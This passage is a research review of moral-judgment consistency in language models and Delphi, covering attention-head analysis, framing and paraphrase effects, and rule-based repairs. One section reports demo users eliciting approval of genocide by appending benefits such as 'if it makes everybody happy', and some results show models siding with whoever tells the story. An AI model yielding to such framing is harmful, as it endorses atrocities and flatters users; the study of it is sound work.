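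| Taste | Trimming | Hacking | the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

Five people who did not know the intended standards rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed with the intended answer. This left 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about the other four standards and 40 about things such as a good or bad harvest. The raters also scored how moral the issue was on a scale from 0 to 3, averaging 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the 107 pairs about other standards. Only 22 of those 107 concern etiquette. The rest concern prudence, taste and evidence, which are mostly not norms that a group maintains.

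Each phrase appeared in an unfinished sentence that ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The gap between the two versions' scores measures how much more favorably the model rates the better one.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce this preference. They concentrated on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To test a head, they ran the model on "Mocking a crying child" but replaced that head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child". If the score moved, the head had helped to determine it. They repeated this for every head and calculated

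share of one head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

For example, if replacing one head moves the score by 0.06 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.60, that head's share is 10%. Shares are needed because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs than on pairs about neutral matters in an earlier comparison, so comparing raw effects would have made most of the network look specialised for morality.

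In each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads that had stood out most on an older set of moral pairs and tested them on the new pairs. The heads' combined share was no larger on moral pairs than on the others, with an average ratio of 1.00 when the sentence contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. It should have been much larger if these heads were specialised for morality. Comparing moral pairs with each of the other standards separately, including etiquette, gave a similar result.

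Removing the ten heads, by replacing their output with its average value, had similar effects on both kinds of pair. With "morally" in the sentence, it reduced the typical model's preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other pairs. The heads also mattered for text that Liga and colleagues had not written. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the score gap between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

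These heads evidently do more than help the model judge conduct. When the sentence ended in "is", their share was just as large on pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done anything wrong. They seem to help the model tell good from bad in general.

Results from another method give reason for caution about earlier claims to have found "moral" parts of networks. Researchers can train a second program to break down a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, some of which appear to match a recognisable idea. The features that had seemed moral were mostly responding to the word "morally". When sentences ended in that word, the features were 70% to 99% as active for phrases about things, such as a harvest, as for moral phrases. They were nearly inactive for moral phrases without it.

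The models contain information about which standard applies. Liga and colleagues showed them five example sentences, then had them complete each phrase followed by "is a matter of". The models' preferred answer among the five standards matched the human raters' 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But this information has little influence on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, the researchers located the pattern of internal activity associated with moral words and removed it or replaced it with the pattern for another standard. In seven of them, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, and the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

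Pairs that differ only in who gets hurt gave a similar result. In one pair, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral failing, or without fastening their own, which is mainly imprudent. Liga and colleagues tested 23 such comparisons on each model, with and without the word "morally". In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and wording, the model had a clearly stronger preference when the harm fell on other people. The other 17 showed no clear difference.

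Liga and colleagues do not take their results as evidence for or against Turiel, because a language model's components may be organised differently from a human mind. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026 are likely to have, and none of their phrases puts two norms in conflict. Shared machinery is not necessarily a defect. The guest who sees the stranger choking has to compare a breach of manners with a death, which a common scale of good and bad would make possible.

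It would help only if the scale gave the death much more weight, and the models' scores don't show that moral matters generally count for more. The moral pairs stood out clearly only when the prompt contained the word "morally". When the sentence ended in "is", the typical gap between the better and worse versions was 0.71 for moral pairs, 0.68 for the other standards and 0.64 for things such as harvests, out of a possible 2. When it ended in "is morally", the gaps were 1.00, 0.69 and 0.37. These gaps measure how firmly a model prefers one version, not how serious it rates the difference.

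## How much do verdicts change with the wording?

Liga and colleagues found that adding the word "morally" to a sentence made models prefer the better of two actions more strongly when the difference was moral. Whether such an effect is a fault depends on how the new words change the question. Delphi's verdict on ignoring the boss's call during working hours is "it's wrong". The verdict should stay the same for "Not picking up when your boss rings during working hours", which describes the same act. "Leaving your boss hanging" also describes that act, but in words that favor the boss. "Ignoring the call because you are in a meeting" adds a fact that should change the verdict.

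Rewording a description keeps its facts and slant. Changing the viewpoint or emphasis keeps the facts but alters who tells them or which ones stand out. Changing the facts alters the case itself. A good model should ignore rewordings and respond to facts that matter. Changes of emphasis are harder to assess, because the way people tell a story can be evidence about what happened. They are especially important when norms conflict, because a description can mention one norm and leave out the other. For example, "lying to your brother" and "sparing your brother's feelings" may both describe the same answer about his wedding speech.

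### Tradition, scripture and family

Fraser and colleagues found the best-documented inconsistencies in Delphi by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. One questionnaire measures how far people think tradition, religion or personal freedom can make an action right. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale, but Delphi can only output agreement, disagreement or a neutral answer. Fraser and colleagues therefore wrote ten prompts for each statement, gave one point to each answer that supported the statement and half a point to each neutral one, and added up the points.

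Delphi's verdicts disagreed with both "An action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of ..." and the same prompt with "may be wrong" in place of "can never be wrong". The verdicts are inconsistent, because if the first statement is false, the second must be true. The facts are the same in both prompts, so Delphi failed to handle a rewording.

Delphi usually handled plain negation correctly. On another questionnaire, it agreed with every statement, such as one about being proud of one's country's history, and disagreed with almost every direct negation. It seems to have had trouble with words such as "never", "may" and "sometimes". It nearly always agreed with statements like "Sometimes I am proud of my country", which most people would take to imply "but not always". Jiang and colleagues had varied the punctuation, capitals and word endings in the training data to make Delphi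 less sensitive to surface form, but a model can't learn what "never" rules out from those variations.

Fraser and colleagues also report that Delphi gave opposite answers to the claims that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition and that it can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures. Over ten prompts each, religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10 and scripture scored 10. They count this as an inconsistency because the questionnaire treats both statements as signs of the same religious ethic. But tradition and scripture are different things, and many Protestants would give scripture much more authority. Changing the wording here also changes the facts being judged, so the difference in scores isn't necessarily a mistake. The perfect score for scripture is still odd, because Delphi's answers to the same questionnaire put personal freedom above religion, while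 a rule that scripture can never lead to a wrong action would put religion first in every conflict.

A third example is weaker because its two statements are compatible. Delphi gave positive verdicts on the statements that people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong and that an action may be right if it opposes the family's beliefs. A woman can stand by her family and still reject its politics, and if loyalty is a prima facie duty in Ross's sense, other duties will sometimes outweigh it.

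### The switch and the footbridge

Another questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarian thinking, whether everyone's welfare counts equally and whether harming someone can be justified for the greater good. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement about equal welfare and with none that allowed harm. Fraser and colleagues therefore expected a negative verdict on the trolley problem, in which pulling a switch diverts a runaway streetcar from five workers onto a track where it will kill one man. Delphi's verdict was "It's ok". When the only way to stop the streetcar was to push a large man off a footbridge, its verdict was "It's not ok". It also gave negative verdicts in eight other dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save the rest.

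The switch and footbridge cases differ in fact as well as wording, and people also tend to find pushing the man less acceptable. Pushing him uses his body to save the five, whereas the man on the side track dies as a side effect, and the five would be just as safe if he weren't there. Many philosophers think this difference matters. Someone who agrees could approve of flipping the switch and still reject harm used as a means, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing, which is one of the questionnaire's items. Delphi's verdict on the switch contradicts its other answers only if those answers rule out every kind of harm for a greater good.

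Fraser and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that "push him" simply sounds more violent than "pull the switch". Delphi was open to that kind of influence. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, report that its first public version called it immoral to violently mash potatoes to feed one's children. A later version did not. "Violently" emphasizes force, but nobody gets hurt. If the wording also drove Delphi's answer to the footbridge case, it matched human opinion for the wrong reason. A blunter version of the switch case, such as "Should you send the streetcar into the man?", would help separate the two explanations.

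In the questionnaire, Delphi's verdicts also depended on whether the prompt described acting or holding back. Delphi called torturing the innocent person wrong, but classed *not* torturing them as discretionary, with the phrase "It's expected". Most of the prompts that described holding back received the same neutral class. But if torturing the person is wrong, not torturing them is required, not discretionary. Fraser and colleagues relate the pattern to the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The pattern also makes it harder to use Delphi to rank two norms, because the answer will look firmer if the question describes the act than if it describes the refusal.

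### Christmas presents

Allen and Karlan also asked Delphi about spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's own children. Its verdict was "reasonable" for $15, "okay" for both $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. Each sum is a thousand times the one before, so these are large changes of fact.

The verdicts never move in the wrong direction as the presents get more expensive, but they hardly change until the presents cost more than most countries could easily afford. Delphi had the same weakness in the hand-made situations, where it judged the direction of a change better than its size. Parents' generosity competes here with a norm against waste, and a model that weighed the two would presumably rate spending $15 million as less acceptable than spending $15,000.

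Allen and Karlan describe Delphi's output as a statistical blend of crowdworkers' opinions about verbally similar situations. Few crowdworkers can have written rules about presents worth $15 million, but many must have written that it is fine to buy things for one's children. A sentence about a $15 million present still resembles those rules, because adding "million" barely changes its wording. Relying on verbal similarity can therefore make Delphi both too sensitive to words and not sensitive enough to facts.

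### "Have the right" and "should have the right"

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for social bias with sentences based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 identities, such as women, poor people and people from North Korea, to make 8,094 prompts of the form "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted each disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", errors fell to 0.2%, or about 16.

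Adding the single word "should" changes what the sentence claims. "People from North Korea have the right to leave their country" can mean that they are entitled to leave, which is a moral claim, or that their government lets them, which is false. Adding "should" removes the second meaning. Jiang and colleagues interpret the results this way, as a contrast between the current world and an ideal one, and suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations against bias. On that interpretation, some of the 105 disagreements aren't errors.

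The pattern of errors only partly fits this explanation. Errors were most common for groups defined by wealth and class, at about 6%, but poor people have the legal right to own property in most countries. Delphi made no errors for any gender or sexual orientation, although a model describing the current world should have disagreed with many of those prompts, because the laws of many countries still deny rights to women and gay people. Delphi may instead have disagreed with sentences about poor people owning property because poverty and ownership seldom appear together in text, which would be a real bias.

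A third possibility is that the word "should" makes Delphi more likely to agree with a sentence. Errors would then fall even if Delphi had learned nothing about aspirations. The design can't rule this out, because every sentence in both sets counts as true and a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. Adding sentences that Delphi ought to reject, such as "rich people should have the right to own slaves", would test this. The gap between the two wordings remained in the retrained version, Delphi+, with error rates of 0.7% and 0.1%.

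The result is therefore best treated as a change of meaning, possibly with a wording effect mixed in. It also shows how easily a test can confuse descriptive and injunctive norms. Asking whether the poor "have the right" to something can mean asking what happens or what ought to happen.

### Retelling Reddit disputes

Fraser and colleagues tested one version of Delphi through its website and gave examples of inconsistency, but didn't measure how often it occurred. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how often different kinds of edit change newer models' verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum about quarrels, which also supplied situations for Social Chemistry 101. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and four other models judged them, giving 129,156 judgments. The models could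 find the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one at fault, or answer that the post didn't give enough information.

Three of the 11 edits were small surface changes: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding one, such as that the weather was warm. Two removed Reddit's jargon and retold the post in either the first or the third person. Six added or altered a sentence to influence the verdict, for instance "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all kept the central conflict.

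A flip is a verdict that differs from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original post. The "runs differ" column shows how often those three runs did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Runs differ | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
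| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits cause little more than the models' ordinary variation. This probably understates the edits' effect a little, because the two measures aren't equivalent. Suppose a model choosing between two verdicts gives its usual one nine times in ten. Three runs will fail to match 27% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority of the three only about 12% of the time. Chance alone should therefore produce fewer flips than the "runs differ" column suggests, and surface edits probably cause some of the 7.5%. Some of these edits also change more than the wording. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, where they may well matter.

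Changing the point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, which is much too large a share to be chance, but who tells the story may account for only a small part of the effect. Most of the original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person version mainly replaces phrases such as "AITA" with "Am I at fault". It still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the instructions to each format, so the models' instructions changed along with the story. They acknowledge that their retellings can alter how responsible people seem, or how close they seem to one another. In one third-person version, "my ex" became "their partner", which could affect who ought to keep a gaming chair.

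Changing only the instructions changed many verdicts. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt, changed 22.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the 100 posts contained equal numbers of each main verdict and so included more cases that flip easily. When the models received only the post and could respond freely, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. However, another model sorted these free responses into verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time.

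Only some of the persuasive sentences add facts. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a habit, while "I don't think I did anything wrong here" expresses only the narrator's attitude. The admission of a habit changed 12.1% of verdicts, only slightly more than the 11.0% changed by the self-defence. The self-defence also tended to backfire, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

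A more direct test of viewpoint is to let each side tell the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a model this way before and after training it to argue about moral questions. When each side of the same dispute told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Training did reduce the effect of option order. Reversing two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%.

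### Asking whether someone should not

Newer models behave much like Delphi, which rejected both "never wrong" and "may be wrong". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked each model to agree or disagree with a proposal of the form "They should do it" and with the same proposal using "should not". They also tested two other wordings and ran each wording 30 times per model and dilemma, collecting about 27,000 decisions.

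Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both count here as support for the action. Four small open models, with one to four billion parameters, supported the action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not", so they disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals in either form. The larger commercial models were mostly more consistent, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59% when "not" appeared.

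A model can reject both proposals without strictly contradicting itself, because an action can be permissible without being required. In that case it is false both that someone should do it and that they should not. The models could only agree or disagree, so they had no simple way to express this. Elkins and Chun checked for it by having people read 198 of the responses in full, and only one response clearly treated the action as merely permissible. The readings also showed that the agree-or-disagree measure overstates real support for the action by 38%, and that 13% of the responses gave reasons that contradicted their own decision. The verdicts are unstable, but the swing from 24% to 77% exaggerates how much.

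A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions. For each dilemma, Elkins and Chun measured the difference in the rate of support for the action between the wording that produced the most support and the wording that produced the least. The average difference was 0.52, where 0 means the wording has no effect and 1 means it completely reverses the answer. However, two of the four wordings also mention the goal of the action, as in saving someone "even if" it means breaking a rule. This emphasizes the benefit and changes what the model has to endorse, so 0.52 is an upper limit on the effect of wording alone.

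Ordinary paraphrases seem to matter less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares 262 prompts with paraphrases that two judges had checked for meaning. In one prompt, steady rain falls on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across four models, the paraphrases did not reliably change how often the living subject came first. But individual verdicts can flip in both directions without changing the average, and the paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

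### Unrelated stories

An edit can also leave the case unchanged and put irrelevant text before it. When Shaw and colleagues placed unpleasant stories before items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, Qwen's average probability for "it's wrong" almost tripled. The stories averaged 941 characters, while the Norm Bank items averaged 57. Shaw and colleagues took the stories from a collection of short texts that people had rated for emotional tone, and removed the most upsetting ones because a death in the family, for example, might excuse someone from their usual duties.

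They also used MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two options each. In the clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, one option follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. The table gives the average probability of the option that follows the rule.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
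| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's 30-point drop is the largest in the table, but about two thirds of it also appears with neutral stories, so it mostly reflects difficulty with long, irrelevant text. Qwen's drop is smaller but depends more clearly on the unpleasant content. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four, barely changed.

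The direction of the effect also varied with the task. On 250 Reddit posts, Qwen's average probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 48.5% without a story to 22.1% after neutral stories and 12.4% after unpleasant ones. The same kind of story made Qwen harsher on the Norm Bank items but much more lenient towards people describing their own quarrels, so a simple correction for harshness would not work. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama.

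Shaw and colleagues admit that whether a detail is morally irrelevant is partly a matter of opinion. In the MoralChoice tests, the unpleasant event happens to the person who then has to decide, and some people might judge someone less harshly after a frightening encounter. But hardly anyone would consider the encounter a reason to ignore a hit-and-run victim.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them identify equivalent descriptions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with this reasoning on and off. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on 100 scenarios, three times in each mode.

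Only ten pairs of scenarios tested paraphrase. Every model gave the same verdict to both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 matched on all ten pairs without reasoning and nine with it, while the other three models' counts did not change. Madur had expected paraphrases to cause more trouble. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest problem, since a model that is consistent 90% of the time would be consistent on all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They are also too few to show whether reasoning helps or hurts, because Claude and DeepSeek each changed by only one pair.

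Madur also changed details about the people in ten other scenarios, such as their race, religion, age or criminal record. DeepSeek's verdict changed with these details in three of the ten scenarios with reasoning off and in one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two scenarios to one, and the other two models stayed at one. Most of these details shouldn't affect a verdict, but a criminal record might sometimes be relevant, so some of the differences may not be errors.

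Larger tests suggest that reasoning reduces instability without removing it. Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of their stories in the clear cases. One of Qwen's reasoning texts, however, used an unpleasant story to explain what the user was likely to do, on the grounds that the user might be in a bad mood. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to their four wordings with reasoning than without it. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions given to four reasoning models, 19.4% of verdicts still flipped.

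In Madur's comparison, the average amount of reasoning per answer ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so "with reasoning" can mean anything from a sentence or two to several pages. All the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Where the flips gather

Some verdicts flipped much more often than others. In the Reddit study, the edits flipped 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault and 50.6% of verdicts that everyone was, compared with 29.8% of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone and 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the overall flip rate of 12.4%, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva elsewhere give 30.2% for cases where no one was at fault, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The pattern also partly reflects how common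 each verdict is, since more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person and most flips went towards that verdict.

The models' own variation gave some warning of which posts would flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the posts 15 times on each model and measured the spread of the verdicts with normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ *p*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. If ten runs give one verdict and five give another, the result is about 0.4. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% when the result was 0.05 and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4. Running a question several times is therefore an easy way to find verdicts that depend heavily on presentation, though it will miss some. For example, GPT-4.1's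 runs hardly ever differed, but the point-of-view edits changed 17.2% of its verdicts.

Disagreement between models has a similar pattern. When the five models in Madur's study answered without reasoning, they all gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 included versions of the footbridge problem, torture to find a bomb, and odd but harmless acts. On average, about 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on a disputed scenario. This rose to 6.7 with reasoning, although the sample is too small to be sure of the improvement.

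A verdict that no one is at fault often means that a norm supported each person. In one of the Reddit posts, a man writes that his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and gently tried to talk her out of it. Protecting her from anxiety conflicted with respecting her choice. Three of the four models decided that no one was at fault. Gemini then replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four models changed their verdicts to blame him. DeepSeek's new explanation was that he should have respected her autonomy. His actions were the same in both versions, so the new tone was enough to change which norm prevailed.

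## Can explicit moral rules correct inconsistent verdicts?

The dispute over the cup of Earl Grey was close, so a change of tone could understandably tip it. But Delphi's verdicts also changed on acts that hardly anyone would consider borderline. For example, Delphi approved of genocide if the genocide created jobs. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* describes how users of the public demo got a similar approval by adding "if it makes everybody happy". Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi called torturing a cat "cruel" with "in secret" added, "bad" with "behind other people" and "okay" with "if others don't see it", though the three phrases mean much the same.

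According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors could fairly easily get "pro-genocidal" answers from the website, and the site had a disclaimer within days. GeekWire reports that the researchers also added filters to correct the output. A filter can catch a phrase that someone has already found, but users can keep attaching new benefits to an atrocity. Jiang and colleagues also tried two broader repairs, one that added training data and one that added explicit rules.

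### Relabelling the public's questions

The first repair was a retrained model, Delphi+. To build it, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities, such as religion and nationality. Crowdworkers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected any answer they thought was wrong. At least three workers checked each query, which produced 200,000 query-answer pairs. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi+ on these pairs and the Commonsense Norm Bank.

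When workers disagreed about a query, the training data kept their different answers. If two workers call an act wrong and a third calls it okay, training pushes the model towards a probability of about two thirds for "wrong", though it still prints the more probable verdict. Showing workers Delphi's answer first was a worse choice, because people tend to accept a suggested answer they might not have given themselves.

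On the human-rights test, the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, a drop of about 50 prompts. It fell most for groups defined by wealth and class, from 6.07% to 2.02%. For religion it doubled from 0.22% to 0.44%, but with 38 prompts for each identity, these figures are consistent with a rise from one error to two. Accuracy on ordinary examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank hardly changed.

The human-rights test contains no trade-offs, so it can't show whether Delphi+ stopped rating atrocities as acceptable when they bring some benefit. The new training data included some trade-offs, but most of it concerned identity. Delphi+ also contains no explicit rule. Jiang and colleagues say it approximates top-down guidance because researchers chose which gaps to fill, though crowdworkers still supplied the judgments.

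### From one description to many judgments

The second repair wraps Delphi in a procedure that uses explicit rules. Jiang and colleagues call the result Delphi-Hybrid and illustrate it with the description "shooting a bear to save your child".

Software first uses words such as "because", "if", "when", "by" and "for" to separate the main event, which contains the leading verb, from the rest of the description. Here the parts are shooting a bear and saving your child. In the example about jobs, they would be the genocide and the employment.

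GPT-3 then writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters remove those that differ too much in length from the original, change who does what to whom, or don't mean the same thing. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts separately. In the illustration, it judges the original as negative but the paraphrase as neutral (discretionary). It judges shooting a bear as negative and saving a child as positive.

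Next, COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of everyday knowledge, draws inferences from the description. It generates five for each of 11 relations, such as what the person wanted, what they needed beforehand and how others see them. In the bear example, its inferences include that the person wanted protection, needed a gun and seems brave. Software counts the morally loaded words in these inferences, and a set of rules turns the counts into further judgments.

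Jiang and colleagues implemented ten principles inspired by the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use, usually without spelling it out. The principles cover killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving people, among other things, and the illustration also includes a rule about obeying the law. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse Gert's theory, and they point out that no theory claims to list every moral rule and that Delphi-Hybrid could use a different set.

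One principle can produce several rules, such as one applied to the whole description and another applied to part of it. In the bear example, one version of the rule against killing gives a negative judgment and another gives a neutral one. The rules about law, pain and "moral valency" (roughly, whether the implications are good or bad overall) all give neutral judgments.

Finally, the system arranges the judgments in a graph and links each pair that violates one of three logical constraints. Under identity, two judgments about the same moral concept should match, so the two versions of the killing rule violate it. Under entailment, one judgment should follow from another. Contradiction covers judgments that are "fundamentally in tension".

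### Choosing which judgments to keep

A solver, a program that searches for the best combination, then decides which judgments to keep. For each judgment *i*, let *x*(*i*) be 1 if the solver keeps it and 0 if not, and let *w*(*i*) be its weight. For each linked pair, *x*(*i*,*j*) is also either 0 or 1. The solver maximises

score = Σ *w*(*i*) *x*(*i*) + Σ *x*(*i*,*j*), where *x*(*i*,*j*) ≤ 2 − *x*(*i*) − *x*(*j*)

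The first sum covers all the judgments and the second covers only the linked pairs. The condition forces *x*(*i*,*j*) to be 0 if the solver keeps both members of a pair, and allows it to be 1 if the solver drops at least one. The score rewards keeping judgments and adds a point for every contradiction that the solver removes. Delphi's judgments of the whole description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while the rules and Delphi's judgments of the parts have a weight of 1.

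This leads to a simple test for any single judgment. Suppose that everything else stays fixed and that the judgment contradicts *k* of the judgments the solver has kept. Keeping it adds *w* points for its weight but loses *k* points, one for each contradiction, so the score changes by

*w* − *k*

The judgment is kept if its weight is greater than the number of kept judgments it contradicts. If the two are equal, keeping or dropping it gives the same score, so the choice is arbitrary.

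A rule with a weight of 1 is therefore sure to be kept only if it contradicts nothing else that the solver keeps. Delphi's verdict on the whole description can survive two contradictions. One rule can't remove it, because keeping only the rule scores 1 + 1 = 2, while keeping only the verdict scores 3 + 1 = 4. Four rules that agree with one another can remove it, because keeping them and dropping the verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, while keeping only the verdict scores 3 + 4 = 7 and keeping everything scores 7 + 0 = 7.

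However, the solver doesn't always remove contradictions. If Delphi's judgment of the original contradicts its judgment of a paraphrase and there are no other conflicts, keeping both judgments gives a score of 6 and keeping only one gives 4, so the solver leaves the contradiction in the graph.

After the solver has finished, the final verdict is the majority among the judgments it kept.

### Mass genocide for greater good

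The published graph for "mass genocide for greater good" has 11 judgments. Delphi's verdict on the original description is neutral.

| Judgment | Source | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass genocide for greater good | Delphi, original | Neutral | 3 |
| Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Delphi, paraphrase | Negative | 3 |
| Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Delphi, paraphrase | Negative | 3 |
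| Mass genocide | Delphi, part | Negative | 1 |
| Achieve a greater good | Delphi, part | Positive | 1 |
| Do not kill (two versions) | Rules | Negative | 1 each |
| Moral impartiality (two versions) | Rules | Negative | 1 each |
| Moral valency (two versions) | Rules | Negative | 1 each |

Nine of the judgments are negative, with a combined weight of 3 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the neutral judgment and the positive one each contradict all nine negative judgments, and there are no other contradictions. This gives 18 linked pairs. These are the scores for some of the solver's 2,048 possible selections.

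| Judgments kept | Weights | Contradictions removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine negative ones | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| The nine and the neutral one | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| The nine and the positive one | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| The neutral and positive ones | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| All 11 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The best selection keeps the nine negative judgments. The neutral verdict has a weight of 3 but contradicts all nine, so it fails the test. The positive judgment of achieving a greater good also fails. The majority vote is then nine to zero, and the final verdict is negative, as in the published result.

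The solver did not change the outcome. A simple vote among all 11 judgments would also have been negative, with nine negative, one neutral and one positive. Gert's principles were not needed either. Three of Delphi's own five judgments were negative, so asking it about the two paraphrases and the two parts and taking the majority would have corrected the mistake. The example is good evidence that Delphi's neutral verdict depended on the wording, but only weak evidence that fixing such errors requires moral rules.

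The rules matter more in the bear example. Two of Delphi's four judgments are negative, one is neutral and one is positive. Four of the five rules are neutral, and so is the final verdict, which reverses Delphi's verdict on the original description. The bear example is also much closer to a real norm conflict than the genocide example, because many people who dislike killing animals would still shoot the bear.

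### More accurate on hard cases, less on ordinary ones

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged demo queries that were difficult for Delphi. Five people labelled each query, and the majority label counted as correct. The test used only two classes, combining neutral with positive. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on these queries, but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank.

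Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If *p* is the share of difficult queries and the rest resemble the Commonsense Norm Bank, the overall change in accuracy is

3.7*p* − 2.0(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is more than about 35%. Most everyday questions are nothing like the attempts to trick the demo, so using the hybrid for everything would probably make Delphi slightly less accurate. But approving of genocide is a worse mistake than calling a harmless habit rude, and many people would accept several mistakes of the second kind to avoid one of the first. A designer could also use the extra steps only for dangerous topics. *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the page that accompanies Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' code, describes the reasoning mechanism as optional.

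The choice of test may explain part of the gain. When a test consists of questions that one system finds hard, a system that answers differently has more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to lose. The test also compares Delphi with the complete hybrid, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed. *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment* presents the 3.7-point gain as the result of completing the top-down part of the framework, but the genocide example suggests that paraphrases and parts could account for some of it.

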